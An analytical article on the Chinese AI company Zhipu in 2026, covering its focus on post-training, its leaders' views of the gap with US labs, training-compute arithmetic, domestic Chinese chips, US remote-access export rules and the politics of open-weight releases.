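Zhipu faced criticism that it could only do post-training, because GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 all used the same base model. A lab makes a base model by pre-training, in which a network learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches the base model to carry out tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. In National Business Daily's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026), Liu replied that post-training still had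 a lot of room for improvement, but that once Zhipu had exhausted that room, further growth would have to come from the base model. He added that work on the next base model had begun.

Liu said a model's ability depends on four things: the size of the base model, its "effective depth", the depth of training, and the task environments used in training. Zhipu puts its resources into whichever brings the largest gains at the time. For GLM-5.3, it expanded reinforcement learning and replaced some ordinary programming exercises with longer engineering tasks. On Zhipu's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2.

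He also divided progress into five stages: chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and AI that improves itself. An agent has to plan far ahead and recover from its mistakes, while co-work requires results good enough to hand to a professional for review. Zhipu places itself between coding and the next two stages. For the last stage, Liu proposed "Fully Self Training", in which models help to generate training data, build practice environments and improve the computing system. The company has tried a small part of this by having a model play against itself and using the games as data once other models have checked them.

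Liu said that rivals soon match a lead on any single leaderboard, and that it matters more to keep delivering more intelligence at lower cost. According to 第一财经, he expected the price of a given level of intelligence to keep falling, though a model that made new tasks possible could still command a premium. This forecast describes Zhipu's prices in 2026 better than the one he made in January. His January remark that GLM-4.7 was among the world's leading models also seems less important, since by his own account such a position doesn't last.

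### What Tang and Lin said about the gap

Liu's colleague Tang Jie sounded just as confident on the day of the listing. In a letter to staff, he set Zhipu the goal of becoming a global leader in large models during 2026, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Two days later he was much more cautious at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists the other main speakers as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models.

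Tang said there that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin estimated that the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years was below 20%, and that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's.

Liu could be right about GLM-4.7 and Tang about the gap, because a leaderboard compares models already released, while the supply of chips affects the models labs can build next. Still, Tang's warning deserves more weight than the praise for GLM-4.7, because it went against his interests as a founder of a company that had gone public two days earlier.

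By June he was more optimistic and told Elon Musk that catching up would not take until 2027. Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2, its best-received model so far.

### Measuring the gap

Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. 周 (2026) writes in *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* that the model equalled or beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several core measures. The Beijing Municipal Government says the model ranks among the best open-source models and can work with up to a million tokens at once.

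But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in early July, weeks after GLM-5.2, and Anthropic was selling Opus 5 by late August. GLM-5.2 had matched models that were about to be replaced. Measuring the gap by release often has this problem, because the result depends a lot on whether a Chinese or an American lab released a model last.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead compares each country's best models. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the index's finding that the leading American model was 2.7% ahead in March on Arena, which, like Code Arena, ranks models by blind comparison. Arena ratings work like chess ratings. If the best models score about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is roughly 40 points, and people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time.

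That difference is small, but it is based on answers that a person can judge in a minute or two. If two models both answer ordinary questions well, people have little reason to prefer either, even if only one can finish a day-long programming job. The Arena figure therefore probably understates the gap on the kind of work Zhipu most wants to sell.

Zhipu's 50% improvement with GLM-5.3 doesn't measure the gap with US labs, since it compares the model with its predecessor on a test that Zhipu built. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. Zhipu was therefore not first even among companies that publish their models. The ranking doesn't give the distance to OpenAI or Anthropic, though Raschka assumes in his title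 that there is a gap. At that point, Tang's prediction to Musk had less than a month left to come true.

### Why computing power matters

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much arithmetic pre-training takes:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

According to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3-Flash on about 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 18 billion active parameters, out of 320 billion in total, to process each token. These figures imply about 3.2 × 10²⁴ training operations.

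For comparison, the computer that Huawei showed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July links 1,024 of its Ascend 950 chips. 杨 (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场* that it can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second in a low-precision format that suits training. At 35% of that speed, a reasonable rate for a real training run, one machine would take about 107 days to pre-train GLM-5.3-Flash. Ten would take about 11 days if speed increased in proportion to the number of machines.

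A Chinese company with a few thousand good domestic chips can train a small model. The chip shortage is a bigger problem for large models and for the experiments that come before the final training run. A lab with ten times as much computing power as its rival can test ten ideas at full size, while the rival has to guess which one will work. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of chips, because the model has to write out long attempts, many of which fail.

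Serving customers takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, but it continues for as long as customers use the model. Zhipu's token use had grown fortyfold by August while its cost per token had fallen to a fifth of the earlier level, so its total cost rose about eightfold. Demand grew faster than efficiency, so better engineering evidently didn't free many chips for training. At AGI-Next, Lin also complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power.

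According to 李, Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion in July by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each. That was more than seven times what its listing had raised. The new money, roughly 27 billion yuan, was enough for more than six years of research at the pace of early 2026, so the January estimate that Zhipu might run short within about three years no longer applied. Getting enough chips was now a harder problem than funding.

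### Zhipu's bet on post-training

Tang told analysts in August that Zhipu had finished the GLM-5 base model, which has about 745 billion parameters, in January. He said the company had planned from the start to use it for more than six months, and described this as a choice, not a sign that Zhipu couldn't train another. Chinese labs generally have 30 to 50 trillion tokens of training data, he said, and with that much data, simply adding parameters brings little benefit. He also said the best model size was open to debate when computing power is limited.

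The second reason is more convincing than the first. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found that about 20 training tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. By that rule, 30 to 50 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 1.5 to 2.5 trillion parameters, two to three times the size of GLM-5. The rule comes from models that use all their parameters on every token, whereas GLM-5 uses only some of them, and it doesn't account for data quality. But it suggests that a shortage of chips, more than a shortage of text, kept Zhipu from building a larger base model.

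Post-training was an efficient use of the chips Zhipu had. The company needed only a month of additional training to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Tang pointed out that programming also suits reinforcement learning particularly well, because a computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests.

Liu was probably right, though, that this would not be enough for long. Zhipu also acknowledged in its results that the base model limits what post-training can achieve. The company wants its next base model to be larger, take in longer documents and handle images and other media from the start. Management would not disclose the model's size and told analysts only that the company did not want one too big to use in practice, according to 科创板日报's *智谱业绩会* (2026).

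Tang's plan for the following years will need even more computing power. In a letter to staff on 11 July, reproduced by 周, he named three priorities: tasks that take a long time, agent systems that run without supervision, and models that improve themselves. He also wrote that Zhipu had returned fully to base-model research on the day of its listing. Liu's "Fully Self Training" in August is part of the same plan. A model that generates its own data and practises on its own can reduce the need for human-written text and engineers' time, but it uses more chips.

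### What domestic chips can do

Huawei's 1,024-chip machine averages about one quadrillion operations a second per chip, roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Chinese manufacturers try to make up for slower chips by linking more of them. Nearly every chip company at the World AI Conference displayed such a system, and the server maker Sugon showed one designed for 100,000 chips.

Linking chips works less well for training models than for serving them. During training, the chips have to exchange results after every step, so the slowest chip or connection holds up all the others. In an interview with Yang, Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president at the chipmaker Moore Threads, compared the problem to an orchestra of 256 musicians who may each play well but still struggle to play together.

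Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip failed once in five years, a group of 1,024 would have a failure about every 43 hours, and a group of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. Engineers can save the model's state regularly and restart from the last save, but each restart takes time. At the same failure rate per chip, a company that needs twice as many chips to get the same speed would have about twice as many failures.

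When a company serves customers, by contrast, each request is separate, so the company can divide 100,000 chips into many small groups, and a failure interrupts only the requests that one group is handling. Reinforcement learning is in between, since much of the work is generating attempts, which is similar to serving. Zhipu's preference for post-training may therefore be partly due to the chips it could get.

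Large clusters have limits even when they work well. They need more electricity for the same amount of computing, and adding chips does little to speed up a single answer once passing data between them takes up most of the time. Clusters also don't relieve the shortage of chips. Dong said that demand for computing power exceeded supply, and Zhipu has to compete for domestic chips with Alibaba, ByteDance and other buyers.

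### Does Zhipu still need foreign chips?

Zhang Peng said in Changsha on 9 November that Zhipu now both trained and ran models on very large domestic clusters, according to 王, 何 and colleagues' *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (2026). He said Zhipu had worked with Chinese chipmakers on computing, storage and the connections between chips. In his view, this made its technology trustworthy as well as usable.

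There is good evidence for the part about inference. In August Zhipu said that it was running models on about 100,000 domestic chips. But it also described GLM-5.3-Flash, new that month, as the first model it had served at very large scale entirely on domestic chips. This suggests that its earlier models, including the flagship, ran at least partly on foreign chips.

The claim about training is harder to check. In 王 and colleagues' account, Zhang did not name a model that Zhipu had trained this way, say how many chips it took, or say that Zhipu had stopped using foreign chips altogether. The company's board secretary, Xiao Lei, told analysts that its computing power came from its own clusters, rented machines and purchased services, but 第一财经 does not report him saying where the rented machines were or who had made their chips. He said the main question about domestic chips had moved from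 whether they could run the models to whether they were economical.

Chinese labs could legally use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Data centers need a license for advanced AI chips used to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent chips abroad at all.

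If Zhang meant that Zhipu does all its training in China on Chinese chips, the rule should hurt Zhipu less than it hurts Moonshot. Zhipu could still suffer indirectly, because rivals that lose their foreign data centers will look for domestic ones, and Zhipu rents much of its computing power in the same market. The best test of Zhang's statement will be Zhipu's next base model, especially if the company publishes which chips it used for training and how long the training took.

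### A national project

Zhipu's use of domestic chips fits a wider Chinese policy of reducing dependence on American technology. Local governments have invested in the company, and Beijing state funds bought shares in its listing. *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) describes the listing as putting Beijing at the front of the global race, and credits Chinese developers with strong open-source models, good performance and low prices.

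Open-weight release serves the same policy abroad. A foreign government that wants sovereign AI, meaning models and data centers under its own control, can download a GLM model and run it on its own computers. It then doesn't have to send its documents overseas, and no supplier can switch the model off. This is an advantage over renting access to a closed American model, particularly for countries that worry about sanctions. Zhipu can earn money by installing and adapting the model, as it has done in Malaysia and Singapore.

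So far this seems to matter more politically than commercially. Installations in China and abroad together brought in only 13.5% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026. The Chinese government still has reasons to support such projects, which spread Chinese technology and make American export controls look like an attempt to keep AI from poorer countries. At the World AI Conference on 17 July, President Xi Jinping similarly called for a global effort on AI and criticised US curbs on sharing technology, according to Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026).

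OpenAI sees the same projects as a threat. Its June 2025 post about Zhipu, *Chinese Progress at the Front*, warned that the company aimed to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European competitors could. OpenAI put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than US$1.4 billion. OpenAI competes with Zhipu, since it also sells AI infrastructure to foreign governments, but its point about standards doesn't depend on its motives. Once a ministry has built its software and trained its staff around one company's models, switching to another is expensive, even if the original model was free.

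The US government is more concerned about military use and data. The Commerce Department cited China's military modernisation when it put Zhipu on the Entity List in 2025. Tao reports that shortly before November's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems. Data is a serious concern when a customer sends documents to a Chinese company's API, but much less so when the customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The customer still has to check the model for hidden flaws and political bias.

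Another risk of open release, for American models as well as Chinese ones, is that attackers can download a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Tang told analysts that, starting with GLM-5.2, Zhipu and several Chinese security teams had found 2,436 separate vulnerabilities in real software, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Defenders can use such a model to repair their programs, but Zhipu can't take it back once it is released. Tang argues that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). His argument is strongest where defenders can fix a flaw quickly, and weaker for hospitals and factories that take months to update their software.

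The Chinese government may not agree with him either. Popa writes that in July Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. A country that had already downloaded a GLM model could keep using it, but might not get the next one. The country would then depend on Beijing's decision, even though the main reason for choosing an open model was to avoid depending on a foreign government.
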